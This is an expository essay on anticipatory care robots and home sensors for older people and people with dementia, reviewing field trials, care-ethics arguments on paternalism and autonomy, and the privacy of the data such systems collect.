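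The trial is weak evidence against fall detection in general. PwC did not assess the technology and thought the project might have underestimated how long the software would need to adapt to a care home. Software has also improved greatly since 2021, and a current system would probably be better at telling a kneeling nurse from a fallen resident. COTA SA, an older people's organisation, had supported the trial, but its policy officer Slater (2022), in *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, called the technology not yet fit for purpose. She also questioned the choice of tool, arguing that anyone who proposes such a system should first say what problem it will solve, because helping people who have fallen does not necessarily require cameras. In South Australia the original worry was abuse, but a large share of the alerts were about supposed falls.

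### What an unanswered reminder means

A reminder on a tablet is much less intrusive than a bedroom camera, but somebody still has to interpret a missing response. In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) tested a reminder system with two men with dementia and their families. Relatives set reminders in a phone app, which appeared on tablets in suitable rooms, and the man could tap "Done", "Do Later" or "Not Done". The system sent his relatives alerts and reports about missed reminders. They might infer from these how he was coping, but the system itself did not infer what he needed.

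The first man lived in a multigenerational house, where his granddaughter managed the system for four weeks. He or someone else in the house acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders, or 83%. The second man lived in an apartment with his wife and had the system for eight weeks. Their household acknowledged 252 of 979 reminders, or 26%. The lower rate may partly reflect how often the reminders came, since the second household got about 17 a day, compared with five in the first.

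Many of the second man's reminders were based on an ideal routine that his days did not match. He was often out at appointments or late getting home, and sometimes he did the task after the reminder had disappeared. The change to daylight saving time also upset the timing, and at least one bedroom tablet did not work. The first man found the buttons too small for his fingers, and he sometimes tapped "Done" without having done anything. The second man's wife sometimes corrected the record after seeing that he had finished a task. The presence or absence of an acknowledgement was therefore poor evidence of whether a task had been done.

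This is a problem for any system that escalates when someone doesn't respond, as UNH originally planned for missed medicines. In the second household, 727 reminders went unacknowledged. If each had triggered an alert to a relative, there would have been about 13 alerts a day, many of them when the man was just on his way home.

The reminders could also make the second man doubt his memory. His wife recalled that when the tablet asked about something he believed he had already done, he said, "I have no idea what I really do." She found the system useful, but mainly as "a reminder for me, not for him", because hearing a prompt led her to check on him. She was ill herself and had no time to read the reports. In the other home, the prompts worked better once they included the man's name, because he had not always realised they were meant for him.

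Lai and Mihailidis's study shows that a log of missed reminders can look like decline when the cause is a bus delay or a small button. The study covered only two households, so it cannot show how common any of this is, and they did not set out to test whether reminders improve health.

### Who sets the reminders

In Remindful and another system, Guardian, relatives decided what the person should do and when. Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) tested Guardian in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands in late 2022 and reported the results in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*. The 90 participants included 32 older adults, as well as relatives and professional carers. All but three of the older adults had Guardian at home, for six weeks in Italy and two weeks in the other countries.

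A Misty robot on a table spoke reminders and suggestions at least three times a day. Dutch participants also spent a week with Lizz, a similar character on a screen. Relatives and care workers chose the messages through an app, which also showed them the older person's answers about meals, medicines, sleep and wellbeing. The older adults could start an interaction by touching the robot or the tablet, but they could not set their own reminders.

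Users could silence the system with a sleep mode, which the researchers had added because people in earlier tests wanted to mute it. This helped many users feel in control, but others said they did not feel in control because they had trouble with the tablet or could not enter their own appointments. Muting a schedule set by someone else gives users some control, but much less than setting it themselves.

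Guardian's fixed times also worked badly for some people. When one woman had to take her medicine depended on when she finished dinner, and the system could not adjust to that. A system that anticipated her needs might have helped, but so might a button that let her start the reminder herself after dinner.

When the researchers asked whether the robot influenced them, Swiss participants gave an average of 1.8 out of 7. The Dutch averages were 3.6 for Misty and 2.5 for Lizz. (The Italian averages are hard to trust, because the published spread of answers is wider than a seven-point scale allows.) Even so, the older adults said they always followed the reminders. One of them explained that the task "was always already in my head". If so, a log would record the reminder as successful even though it had changed nothing. Hofstede and colleagues also suggest that people may have overestimated how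 well they were managing without help.

Many participants thought the robot would be more useful to someone frailer. They may have been right, but the trial could not test this well because care organisations had selected people who could take part in interviews. Some participants were ashamed to have the robot in their home because visitors might take it as a sign that they needed care.

### Who gets the robot started

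Co-STAR, the robot that led cognitive stimulation therapy sessions for nine people with dementia, started nothing by itself. Akinrintoyo and Salomons designed it so that the user unlocked a tablet and pressed a button whenever a session suited them. Several participants could not begin without help, so they lacked the full control that this design appears to give. Esther (all names are pseudonyms), who was 81 and lived alone, struggled with the swipe that unlocked the tablet. Henry, who was 98 and also lived alone, completed no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. Priscilla, 94, completed five with her daughter and missed the two days when her daughter was away.

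The group completed 31 sessions, or 49% of the 63 that the researchers had asked for. Some people did more than one in a day, so sessions took place on only 26 of the 63 days, or 41%. The researchers recorded a main reason for each of the other 37:

| Reason for a missed session | Number |
|---|---|
| Relative or other carer unavailable | 10 |
| Technical failure | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Difficulty with the tablet | 6 |
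| Other priorities | 6 |

In 24 of the 37 cases, the obstacle was the equipment or the lack of a helper. This supports giving the robot somewhat more initiative. If it had offered a session at eleven o'clock and accepted a spoken yes, Esther would not have needed the tablet, provided the robot understood her.

Akinrintoyo and Salomons compare their results with an earlier trial in which relatives led similar therapy. Only 40% of the pairs in that trial managed at least two sessions a week, compared with six of the nine people who had the robot. But the comparison favours the robot, because people pay extra attention to a new device in its first week, and the lead researcher helped with the first session where possible. Two participants stopped using the robot before the week was over. The study shows that some people with dementia will work with such a robot at home and enjoy it, but a week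 is too short to tell whether they would continue or whether their memory would benefit.

### Companions that speak first

ElliQ, a tabletop companion that starts conversations by itself, has far more users than any of these systems. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites a study of 173 people who used it over 30 days, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely. This is encouraging, but asking people whether they feel less lonely cannot show how they would have felt without the robot. The study may also have left out people who stopped using ElliQ.

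The same paper reports that ElliQ's unprompted talk surprised or annoyed some users. In other studies, people found it intrusive or patronising, or felt that it threatened their independence. The same feature may well ease one person's loneliness and irritate someone else, and an average loneliness score would not show this.

American public programmes are nevertheless starting to pay for ElliQ. In July 2026 its maker, Intuition Robotics (2026), referred to "landmark statewide reimbursement" in Washington State. ElliQ is a consumer device that, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, is not intended to detect or treat medical conditions, so buyers cannot rely on medical-device trials for evidence. The study UTMB is recruiting for could provide evidence from outside the company.

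Results for companion robots elsewhere are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people who lived alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved significantly more in the robot group than in the control group. In interviews, users attributed this to companionship, a restored daily routine and more confidence in their abilities. Fifteen people who spent time with LOVOT, a Japanese companion robot, also reported feeling better, although that study had no control group. Some groups of people who used Hyodol, a South Korean companion doll, became slightly less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

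The 60-person study is the strongest of these because it had a control group. But that group had no robot, so the study cannot show whether people benefited from the robot's initiative or just from its company.

### Taking a robot away

*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes how robots affected the work of a Japanese care home. The anthropologist James Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, part of it in this home, which he calls Sakura. The robots there included Hug, a machine for lifting people, and Paro, a plush seal for therapy. Neither anticipates needs, but Wright's account raises the question of who decides whether a resident may keep a robot, which applies equally to robots that do anticipate needs.

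*Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) reviews Wright's book from the perspective of robotics and disability studies. In Wright's account, staff had to move Hug to the resident before every lift, and it was too big for some of the rooms and corridors. It also reduced the joking and gossip that usually accompany a lift, and some care workers felt that it diminished the residents' dignity and the value of their own work. Wright found that each of the robots at Sakura added to the work of front-line staff.

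A resident called Ito, who had dementia and was fond of animals, became strongly attached to the robotic seal Paro. She wanted to eat with it and take it back to her room to be alone, and she talked to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was very good for her, but others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw from people.

Hundt objects that this account largely leaves out Ito's own point of view. Perhaps the common room was too loud or too bright for her, and the seal calmed her and gave her an acceptable reason to leave. People with dementia and autistic people can find background noise overwhelming, and many autistic care-home residents have no diagnosis, although Hundt does not claim that Ito was autistic. If the seal was meeting such a need, taking it away and pushing her to socialise would remove a source of relief and deny her autonomy.

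These are possibilities, and Hundt has no direct evidence about Ito. The staff's unease was not evidence that she was worse off, though they may have been right to worry, since people can enjoy things that leave them lonelier in the long run. Before removing the seal, somebody would need to find out what she got from it, for example by seeing whether she still wanted to leave when the room was quiet. Hundt doesn't argue that every home should buy a Paro, and points to its cost, the extra work and the risk of infection. Hundt also argues that researchers should test alternatives without robots. For Ito, a quieter room might have been one.

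The objection also applies to research, because researchers usually take the robot back when a trial ends. Some of Guardian's users were unhappy when it was taken away. Four of the nine people in the Co-STAR study asked to keep the robot for longer, and one of them, Georgia, had thought she would have it for a month. Agreeing on an end date beforehand makes the removal fairer, but a person with dementia may not remember the agreement.

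### What the trials measured

| System | Users | Length | What it started by itself | What the researchers mainly assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian cameras | 57 residents at two sites | 12 months | Alerts to staff about suspected events | Alerts, care quality, views of residents and staff |
| Remindful | 2 people with dementia | 4 and 8 weeks | Scheduled reminders, alerts to relatives | Acknowledged reminders, caregivers' experience |
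| Guardian | 32 older adults | 2 to 6 weeks | Scheduled reminders and suggestions | Usefulness, trust, feelings of control |
| Co-STAR | 9 people with dementia | 1 week | Nothing | Completed sessions, usability |
| ElliQ | 173 users | 30 days | Conversation, reminders, suggestions | Loneliness |

None of the home trials in the table lasted as long as UNH's six-month pilot with five families. Researchers can discover within a few weeks that a button is too small, but they need longer to discover whether someone stops remembering things for themselves, or what happens to a reminder system as dementia progresses.

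Relatives and staff put a lot of work into these systems, but little of it appears in the results. They entered appointments, unlocked tablets, corrected records and checked rooms after false alarms. Counting these hours in a trial could show whether a system reduces the work of care or moves it from nurses to relatives. Even when a robot gives its user more independence, that may last only as long as a relative is there to operate it.

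Engineers often concentrate on whether the machine works. Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture*, evaluated a robot that talks with people with dementia about their memories. They got its response time below six seconds, and also measured the coherence and stability of its conversations and how usable and engaging people found it. Response time matters because a slow robot is frustrating, but a robot could score well on all these measures while steering its user towards activities they did not want.

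Hofstede and colleagues came closest to measuring autonomy, by asking people whether they felt in control. It would also help to record how often people changed or cancelled a prompt, and whether the system then left them alone. Counts of use can be misleading because they treat a decision to do something else as a failure. Georgia completed only one Co-STAR session, partly because she preferred to spend the time with her visiting grandchildren, and the study counted the other days as missed. The results describe another participant, Julia, as having lost interest, but elsewhere in the paper Akinrintoyo and Salomons write that she asked them, "Is my name going to be everywhere?" and withdrew because of privacy concerns.

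## Is anticipating someone's needs good care?

The trials in homes and care homes don't establish whether anybody received good care, because that depends on what good care is. The most detailed answer comes from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s. Care ethicists start from particular relationships between people who need one another, whereas other moral philosophers tend to start from general rules, good consequences or good character.

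### Tronto's phases of care

The political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as a process that can go wrong at several points. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divided it into four phases and matched each with a virtue. In *Caring Democracy* (2013) she added a fifth phase, which concerns society as a whole.

| Phase | Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Recognising what someone really needs |
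| Caring for | Responsibility | Taking on the job of meeting the need |
| Caregiving | Competence | Doing the work well |
| Care receiving | Responsiveness | Finding out how the person took the help, and adjusting |
| Caring with | Solidarity | Sharing care fairly across society, in ways people can trust |

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) uses the first four phases to re-examine 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes. Most of these robots led exercises, played music or talked, and did little to anticipate needs. But the studies still show where a machine's help falls short of care.

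The case for anticipation looks strongest on attentiveness. Tronto regards ignoring other people as "a form of moral evil", and a sensor can monitor someone around the clock without fatigue. But attentiveness means recognising the real need. In one study, a resident told a robot that he was worried about whether a nurse had given him the right dose of medicine, and the robot's answer dismissed the worry. A sensor on his pill box would also miss the worry, since it could register only that he had opened the box.

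Software can detect a need but cannot take responsibility for what happens next, so a person has to decide how to respond to each inference. If a daughter gets a message that her father has apparently not drunk anything since morning, she has to ring him, drive over or decide to do nothing. Yuan and colleagues found no evidence that any of the robots could take responsibility for care by themselves.

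Tronto argues that good care takes competence as well as good intentions. A robot that keeps interrupting people who are only waiting for their soup to heat gives poor care, even if its voice is kind.

Responsiveness is the weakest phase. One robot's songs brought back traumatic memories for a woman. She talked about them, but the robot kept playing music that made her sad. In another home, a carer noticed that a robot's wrong answers had confused the residents. The carer answered their questions and switched the robot to music, and the residents began to enjoy themselves. An anticipatory system usually records only whether the person said yes or finished the task, which reveals little about how they experienced the help. The Remindful tablet, for example, could log whether a man with dementia tapped a button, but not that its questions made him doubt his own memory.

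Designers could improve on this by having the robot ask afterwards whether the reminder was welcome, or stop offering something after several refusals. In one of the longer projects that Yuan and colleagues reviewed, the original choice of songs proved unpopular, so researchers reprogrammed the robot to ask residents for their favourites. In many of the short trials, however, researchers collected people's opinions but did not then adapt the robot to them.

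Solidarity concerns who gets care and who does the work. Robots could help people in places with few carers, such as rural areas, but they could also make it easier for a society to leave those places short of carers. Some care workers in the 18 studies asked why their employers were buying expensive robots instead of raising wages.

### Whether a machine can care

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet the social and emotional needs of older people. They also predicted that, whatever the designers intend, robots "will inevitably be used to replace human staff" (quoted in Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021, *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*).

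In 2016, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a good old age includes recognition and respect from other people, which matter for a person's welfare whether or not they make the person happier. A robot cannot provide them, so a resident could be perfectly content in a home run by robots and still lack something important to their welfare.

Anticipation is a good test of this view because people often show that they care by remembering what someone likes. When a neighbour brings you tea without sugar because she remembers how you take it, part of the gift is that she bothered to remember, and a robot that brings the right tea does not provide that part.

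In one of the 18 studies, a man was pleased that a robot greeted him by name every day, and he said that nobody else at the care centre responded to him as it did. His case doesn't refute Sparrow. A person was controlling the robot's conversation remotely, so some of the attention the man valued may have been human. Sparrow also claims that recognition matters beyond how people feel, so evidence about feelings cannot refute him. That makes his claim hard to test. It also allows that a resident could know exactly what the robot is and still prefer its company to a hurried carer's.

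Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, suggest that users may interpret a robot's personalised behaviour as intentional or caring, and may then be easier to influence. They cite evidence from healthcare that people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. If they are right, a woman might agree to a walk she doesn't want because the robot seems to care about her.

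Noel and Amanda Sharkey took a more mixed view in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They thought robots could make older people less dependent on others and give them more chances to socialise. But they warned that robots could also reduce human contact, privacy and personal liberty, make people feel handled like objects, and deceive or infantilise them. They concluded that robots could improve older people's lives if society introduced them with foresight and careful guidelines. On this view, whether a robot benefits someone depends largely on the particular robot and what it replaces.

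Anticipation raises both the possible benefits and the possible harms of robot care. A robot that notices a woman getting up at night could light her way to the bathroom without her having to call and wait. It can only do this by monitoring her bed, and if the night carer then stops looking in, she loses a visit. Leineweber and colleagues point out a tension in the common reply that robots free carers to spend more time talking with people, because social robots take on the talking themselves. They add that chores such as dressing someone or carrying things often provide moments of human contact, so a robot that does these chores may also remove that contact.

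### Designing for care, and the work it makes

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, wants designers to deal with these questions before they build anything. As Yuan and colleagues describe her method, the designer first specifies the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then works out how the robot would strengthen or weaken each of Tronto's values in that practice. Van Wynsberghe replaces responsiveness with reciprocity to stress that carer and recipient respond to each other.

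In a walking group for people with dementia, the carers normally chose the route according to how the residents were that day and kept adjusting their speed. When a robot joined as a walking companion, the carers had to follow its fixed route at its programmed pace. This made it harder to adjust to the residents, which was a large part of the care. A designer who described the practice as "walking from A to B" would miss this and think the robot suited it well.

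The method's main difficulty is that designers have to predict how a robot will affect a place they may barely know. Consulting residents and carers helps, but people who have never lived with a robot struggle to foresee its effects. Yuan and colleagues say that researchers have rarely used the method in empirical studies. Their review suggests that carers should be involved throughout the design process. In one project, staff invented games for the robot based on residents' tastes, and both staff and residents preferred these to the researchers' games.

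Several of the 18 studies found that robots gave carers extra work:

- Staff had to type everything a small humanoid called Zora said in conversation. A group activity took two carers, one for the robot and one for the residents, although many homes had only one person free to run activities.
- During the COVID-19 pandemic, staff in one home moved a heavy robot over long distances between rooms, because it could not get over doorsteps unaided.
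- Carers in another study compared their robot to one more patient with dementia who needed continuous care.
- Unexplained breakdowns made staff anxious about when the next one would come.

Robots also helped staff. Some carers disliked leading exercises in front of a group and were glad to have a robot do it, and a robot that monitored residents' safety at night left staff less tired. But the night robot's flashing eyes frightened residents and disturbed their sleep.

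The review is good evidence that robots can shift work onto carers, but poor evidence of how much. Yuan and colleagues included only studies with interviews or other qualitative material from both residents and carers, and excluded purely quantitative ones, so they could not total the hours saved and lost. A robot that works by itself would spare staff the typing, but it might give them other work, such as checking its alerts, as happened with the South Australian cameras.

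### Dignity in tasks people prefer to do alone

Felber and colleagues argue that a robot may be better than a person for some tasks. They distinguish the dignity every human being always has from social dignity, which depends on how other people treat us. Social dignity includes self-respect, which people learn early to protect by using the toilet and washing in private. An older person who needs help with these things may therefore feel humiliated if a person helps, but not if a robot does, because the robot is a tool.

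The argument covers only a narrow set of tasks. Felber and colleagues would mostly leave cooking, eating, hair care and medical examinations to people, because those tasks are partly about company. They also expect carers to benefit, since carers might face less sexual harassment and have more time for conversation if robots handled intimate hygiene.

This is a serious objection to the view that human care is always better, but it depends on what the person minds. In a Barcelona hospital where Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied a feeding robot, a 74-year-old man said that other people had to wash, shave and feed him and that he was quite calm about it. He cared about whether the person feeding him was comfortable. Someone else might hate being cared for this way, so a carer would have to ask.

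Care robots also have to work, and one that works badly can leave its users with little dignity. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) quotes a carer in a nursing home in Suzhou, China, who had tried a robot that dealt with urine and faeces. Users had to lie still in one position and the robot rubbed their skin, so the staff went back to doing the job themselves.

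Anticipation weakens the argument further. A toilet aid that works only when its user presses a button is plausibly a tool like any other, but one that predicts when he needs to go has to monitor his bladder and bowels. It may also send that information to a nurse, in which case someone is observing him again, though from outside the room.

### Relational autonomy

The traditional view in medical ethics is that people are autonomous when they decide and act for themselves, without interference. This view can easily make help look like a threat to autonomy, and a person who needs a lot of help look barely autonomous. Supporters of relational autonomy reply that everyone needs other people's support to govern their own life. They argue that help does not in itself reduce a person's autonomy, but that shutting the person out of the decision does.

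Vallès-Peris and colleagues used this idea to interpret their Barcelona study. Nine patients who could barely move their upper bodies each ate five snacks with a robot arm called Nyam. Three patients pressed a button to start each movement, three looked at the robot and opened their mouths, and three had a version that also spoke and encouraged them to eat. How independently the robot acted made no noticeable difference to how the meals went.

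The patients said the robot was good for their autonomy and wellbeing, although they could decide little except whether to sit up or lie down and whether to stop eating. The first patients could eat only skimmed yogurt, because other desserts fell off the spoon. One man asked for custard but didn't get it. He waited over 20 minutes in a crowded room, with the television on and his roommate groaning in pain, while an engineer calibrated the arm.

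The researchers suggest that patients were judging the whole network of people and devices around them, which the robot had joined, and that trust in this network made them feel capable. A simpler explanation is also plausible, which is that the patients were responding to sudden company and attention. A hospital director once came to greet a man who usually spent his days alone. When a researcher asked one patient what he would tell others about the robot, he said that if they could eat by themselves, that was better than anything else.

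Whether people could have changed something that mattered to them is a better test of autonomy than whether they feel autonomous, since they may enjoy an arrangement in which they decide nothing. Suppose a man has agreed that a robot will bring him water at three, and he can move the time or cancel it. The robot is then helping him run his own life, even though it acts before he asks. If his daughter set the time and he can't change it, he has no part in the decision, even on days when he is happy to drink. The Guardian trial was close to the second case, since the older adults could mute the reminders but not set their own.

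### The disability critique

Disabled people have long had others decide what is good for them. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) uses the term "ableist paternalism" for well-meant interference whose only justification is that the person is disabled. It includes giving unwanted help, talking to disabled adults like children, and dismissing their decisions on the assumption that they don't know what they need.

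They trace this partly to the medical model of disability, which treats the problem as a defect in a person's body or mind. Many disability scholars instead locate the problem largely in inaccessible surroundings and unequal power. The choice of model affects what engineers build. The activist Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" for an impressive device that meets a need non-disabled people imagine disabled people have. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of the stair-climbing wheelchair, which is impractical and leaves the building inaccessible.

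They also define robot-mediated paternalism, which occurs when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. They say "mediated" because people designed the robot's behaviour and remain answerable for it. The definition covers the manner of help as well as the purpose. For example, a man may want to eat more healthily and still object to a robot that alerts someone whenever he has cake.

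This is a demanding standard for anticipatory assistance. The video that UNH's robot plays at the microwave may be paternalistic on this definition, even when it helps, if the user doesn't know that the software treats a long pause as confusion. Paternalism in the usual sense requires interfering with a choice, which a helpful video may not do. But the wider definition covers a real problem, because people can't object to a judgement about them if they don't know about it.

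Ghosh and colleagues' main example is María, who has had a stroke and lives alone. Her memory, vision and balance have worsened. She refuses to have a nurse or to move, so her son Matthew offers her a robot that would monitor her health and alert him, but she doesn't want it. Pressing it on her would be paternalistic, and so would sending her son any alert she had not agreed to. Ghosh and colleagues call for mother and son to decide together, but they leave open what should happen if the two cannot agree, and whether Matthew is being overprotective because of prejudice about her new impairments.

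They recommend looking for paternalism at three levels: the unequal power of users, relatives, clinicians and funders; the design process that determines what counts as a benefit; and the robot's behaviour towards the user. Checking all three is helpful because paternalism at the first two levels may not show in the robot's behaviour. The robot may ask politely and accept every refusal while all its questions serve a goal that its user never chose.

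Other researchers have tried giving disabled people more say over the goals. Savage and Curran (2023), in *Disability Rights and Robotics*, worked with disabled people and family carers as co-researchers to ask how robots could support disability rights. Frennert et al. (2026) studied what people with spinal cord injuries thought about assistive robots, including extra robotic limbs, and warned against treating these robots as an inevitable step towards greater autonomy.

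### Sovereignty instead of autonomy

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) proposes a different goal for assistive technology. It analyses 90 papers on the social side of this technology, published between 2011 and 2025, and finds that they tended to equate autonomy with independence, or doing things without other people. Yet disabled people often wanted both more control and more support. Someone who gets around alone in a powered wheelchair still depends on other people for paved roads, electricity and repairs.

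Their alternative is relational sovereignty, which they define as a disabled person's recognised authority to decide when to be independent, when to rely on others and on what terms. A designer would then ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" They borrow the word "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements for self-government and say they do not mean to displace its political meaning there.

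They place experiences on two separate scales, one running from independence to interdependence and the other from conditional to recognised sovereignty. Suppose a woman takes 20 minutes to button her shirt and would rather have a carer do it so that she can get to her painting class. If the carer does it at her request, she relies on someone else but decides how she is helped. If a robot keeps encouraging her to do the buttons herself because her care plan says so, she is more independent but has less authority. A robot that scores itself on the tasks she completes without help would score the second arrangement higher.

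If autonomy means authority over one's own life, it already includes much of relational sovereignty. The new part is the word "recognised", which matters because a person's authority has little effect if relatives and staff ignore it or default settings override it. The evidence behind the proposal cannot show how common these conflicts are, because the first author chose the 90 papers from a set of 605 partly for what they said about independence and interdependence. Asking "Do they get to decide?" also helps a carer less when someone with dementia wants one thing in the morning and the opposite at night.

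### The case for protective defaults

Somebody has to choose a robot's defaults, which are what it does when its user has not chosen anything. Andriella and colleagues point out that leaving every setting to users takes effort and disadvantages people who lack technical skill, time or confidence. The people who most need protection may be the least likely to open a settings menu, so a robot that does nothing until its user sets it up can fail them.

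Carers also have to consider that some mistakes do more harm than others. If María has another stroke and nobody finds out for a day, the harm may be permanent, while an unnecessary call from Matthew annoys her a little. Even Ghosh and colleagues accept that carers of people with dementia may sometimes need to override a decision for safety. Li discusses a robot that stops someone from leaving a building. Stopping them may support their autonomy if they cannot make that decision safely, but it also restricts their freedom to decide.

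These are good reasons for some protective defaults, but the argument from unequal harm has limits. It applies to strokes and serious falls, but not to skipped exercises or an unwashed face, where being wrong about what someone wants is about as bad as missing a need. Protection also does more harm than it seems to when false alarms are frequent, since each one is an intrusion.

María objects to a robot that sends Matthew alerts "every time something happens". She might accept one that calls him only if she is on the floor and doesn't answer. That default would protect her from the danger he fears most without giving him daily reports on how she is coping. If she understood the risk and refused even this robot, the argument from unequal harm would not show that Matthew was entitled to install it, because the life at risk is hers.

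### How far the literature agrees

Leineweber and colleagues found broad agreement in the 248 publications they reviewed about which topics matter, but much less about the answers. The same topics are described as both benefits and dangers. For example, some writers say robots restore privacy by taking over from human carers, while others say robots invade it by collecting data. A monitoring function might let one person stay at home for longer but feel like a serious intrusion to another.

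The review lists 13 unsettled questions, including when a robot may act without consent to protect someone, who should decide when a person is cognitively impaired, and how to understand care. It cannot show which answers have the most support, because the reviewers described the arguments without weighing them or grading their quality, and after the first 100 publications they mostly recorded only new points. They also warn that many of the claims, both hopeful and fearful, lack sufficient evidence. Their search ended in March 2023, so the review includes little about newer systems.

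The closest thing to a consensus is that robots should not replace human relationships. Felber and colleagues report that scholars generally agree on this, but are more willing to accept robots where human contact is absent or inadequate. Residents and carers in many of the 18 care-home studies also strongly opposed replacement. But contact can be inadequate for very different reasons. Brenda and Brian Marquis could not find enough home care workers, so their robot mostly filled hours when nobody would have come. If a care home buys a robot and then leaves a post vacant, the purchase itself makes human contact inadequate.

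## What does the robot learn about a person, and who sees it?

A robot that only obeys commands needs very little data about its user. If a woman says "bring me the blanket", the robot has to understand the sentence and find the blanket, and then it can delete the recording. To bring the blanket before she asks, it has to predict when she will get cold, which requires a record of earlier evenings.

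The record has to be long because people's habits are irregular. Suppose a man naps after lunch on about 80% of days. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, software needs about 60 days of observations. For a weekly habit, such as a Sunday phone call, it needs about 60 weeks. Some things are quicker to learn. *I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 people in Philadelphia with mild cognitive impairment who had lived for a year with a sensor that measured how they walked, as an early warning of falls. The system took up to ten days to learn each person's normal walk, then had to keep measuring to detect any change from it.

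### What one day can reveal

Suppose a man of 79 lives alone with a care robot that listens for speech, motion sensors in every room, a pressure sensor under his mattress and a contact on the front door. An ordinary day might look like this:

| Time | Readings | What software might infer | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10, 03:40, 05:05 | He leaves the bed, and the bathroom sensor detects motion | Three toilet trips, perhaps a urinary infection if he usually makes one | Tea late in the evening |
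| 00:00 to 07:30 | Frequent movement on the mattress | Poor sleep | A hot night |
| 08:00 to 13:00 | No motion in the kitchen | No breakfast and nothing to drink | Biscuits and a jug of water by his chair |
| 14:00 to 16:00 | The front door opens, then motion in two rooms at once | A visitor | The robot setting off a sensor |
| 18:00 | Short, flat answers to the robot | Low mood | Football on television |
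| 21:00 | Repeated coughing | The start of a chest infection | Dust |

The man is invented, but current sensors can supply much of this information. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) reports that mattress sensors measure sleep less accurately than a sleep laboratory, but at least as well as the movement trackers clinicians use elsewhere. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced kitchen activity as a possible sign of lost appetite. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, simple software can detect repeated coughing, and other software estimates emotions from faces, posture and voice. Mood is probably the least reliable inference in the table, because people express emotions very differently.

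Most of these readings mean little on their own. Tea could explain one night of toilet trips, but probably not ten in a row. A long record therefore improves guesses about his health, but also about the rest of his life. If the door opens every Thursday evening and the sensors detect two people until Friday morning, the system has recorded a relationship that he may not have mentioned to his children.

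### Who receives the data, and what they can do with it

Relatives are often the first to see the data. A daughter who learns that her father has stopped using the kitchen can ring him or bring dinner, but she can also use the log to argue that he should move into a care home. Schoenfeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people were reluctant to tell relatives or clinicians about difficulties at home because they feared having to move out. With a sensor in the home, they can no longer keep those difficulties to themselves. Lahr and colleagues add that relatives may look at data out of curiosity as well as concern.

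A care provider can use the data to time visits better, notice an illness early or decide that someone needs fewer visits. The provider may also give the data more weight than the person's own account. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025). One professional said it might be "harder to take their needs seriously" when clear facts contradicted what a person had told her.

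Manufacturers can use the data to improve their software, develop products and plan their sales, and they may pass some of it to other companies. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026) placed a small talking robot called RoBoHoN with five women in Japan. When the robot listened, it sent the audio through the manufacturer's servers to cloud companies that turned speech into text. The manufacturer's policy was to anonymise any data it used to improve its services, and the researchers explained these arrangements when they asked for consent.

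Some robots also let a remote operator connect to help when the robot gets stuck, but the operator may then see the user's living room. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, seven participants had no privacy concerns about such a robot. Two worried that someone might look into their home without telling them, and they wanted a log of every connection.

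The data could also matter to people further from daily care, such as insurers and the police. A relative told Wangmo and colleagues of a fear that a health insurer might notice that someone never moved and raise the premium. Whether an insurer could do this depends on the country and the type of policy. Police investigating a suspected assault could use a door log to establish when a carer arrived, or to challenge the resident's account. They usually need legal authority to demand such records, and they cannot obtain records that the system never kept. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* lists government surveillance and hacking among the risks of storing conversations in the cloud.

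A participant in the same study suggested that the robot might reveal personal information to its next user, a recipient designers could easily overlook. In a retirement home, for example, someone might ask the robot what Karin had told it.

### A daughter and her father's bathroom log

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why the same information can be harmless with one recipient and humiliating with another. It holds that people protect privacy when they pass on information in keeping with the norms of the setting where it was given. To judge a flow of information, you ask whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells his doctor about his bladder expects her to use this to treat him and perhaps to tell a nurse. If she tells his employer, she breaks the norms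 of medicine, even though he told her freely.

Suppose a home system sends a daughter the line "02:10, toilet, six minutes" about her father. In most families, he would decide whether, when and how to tell her about his nights. The system instead reports to her every night, whether or not he feels like mentioning it. Sending two weeks of the same log to a continence nurse who is treating him would fit the norms of medicine much better.

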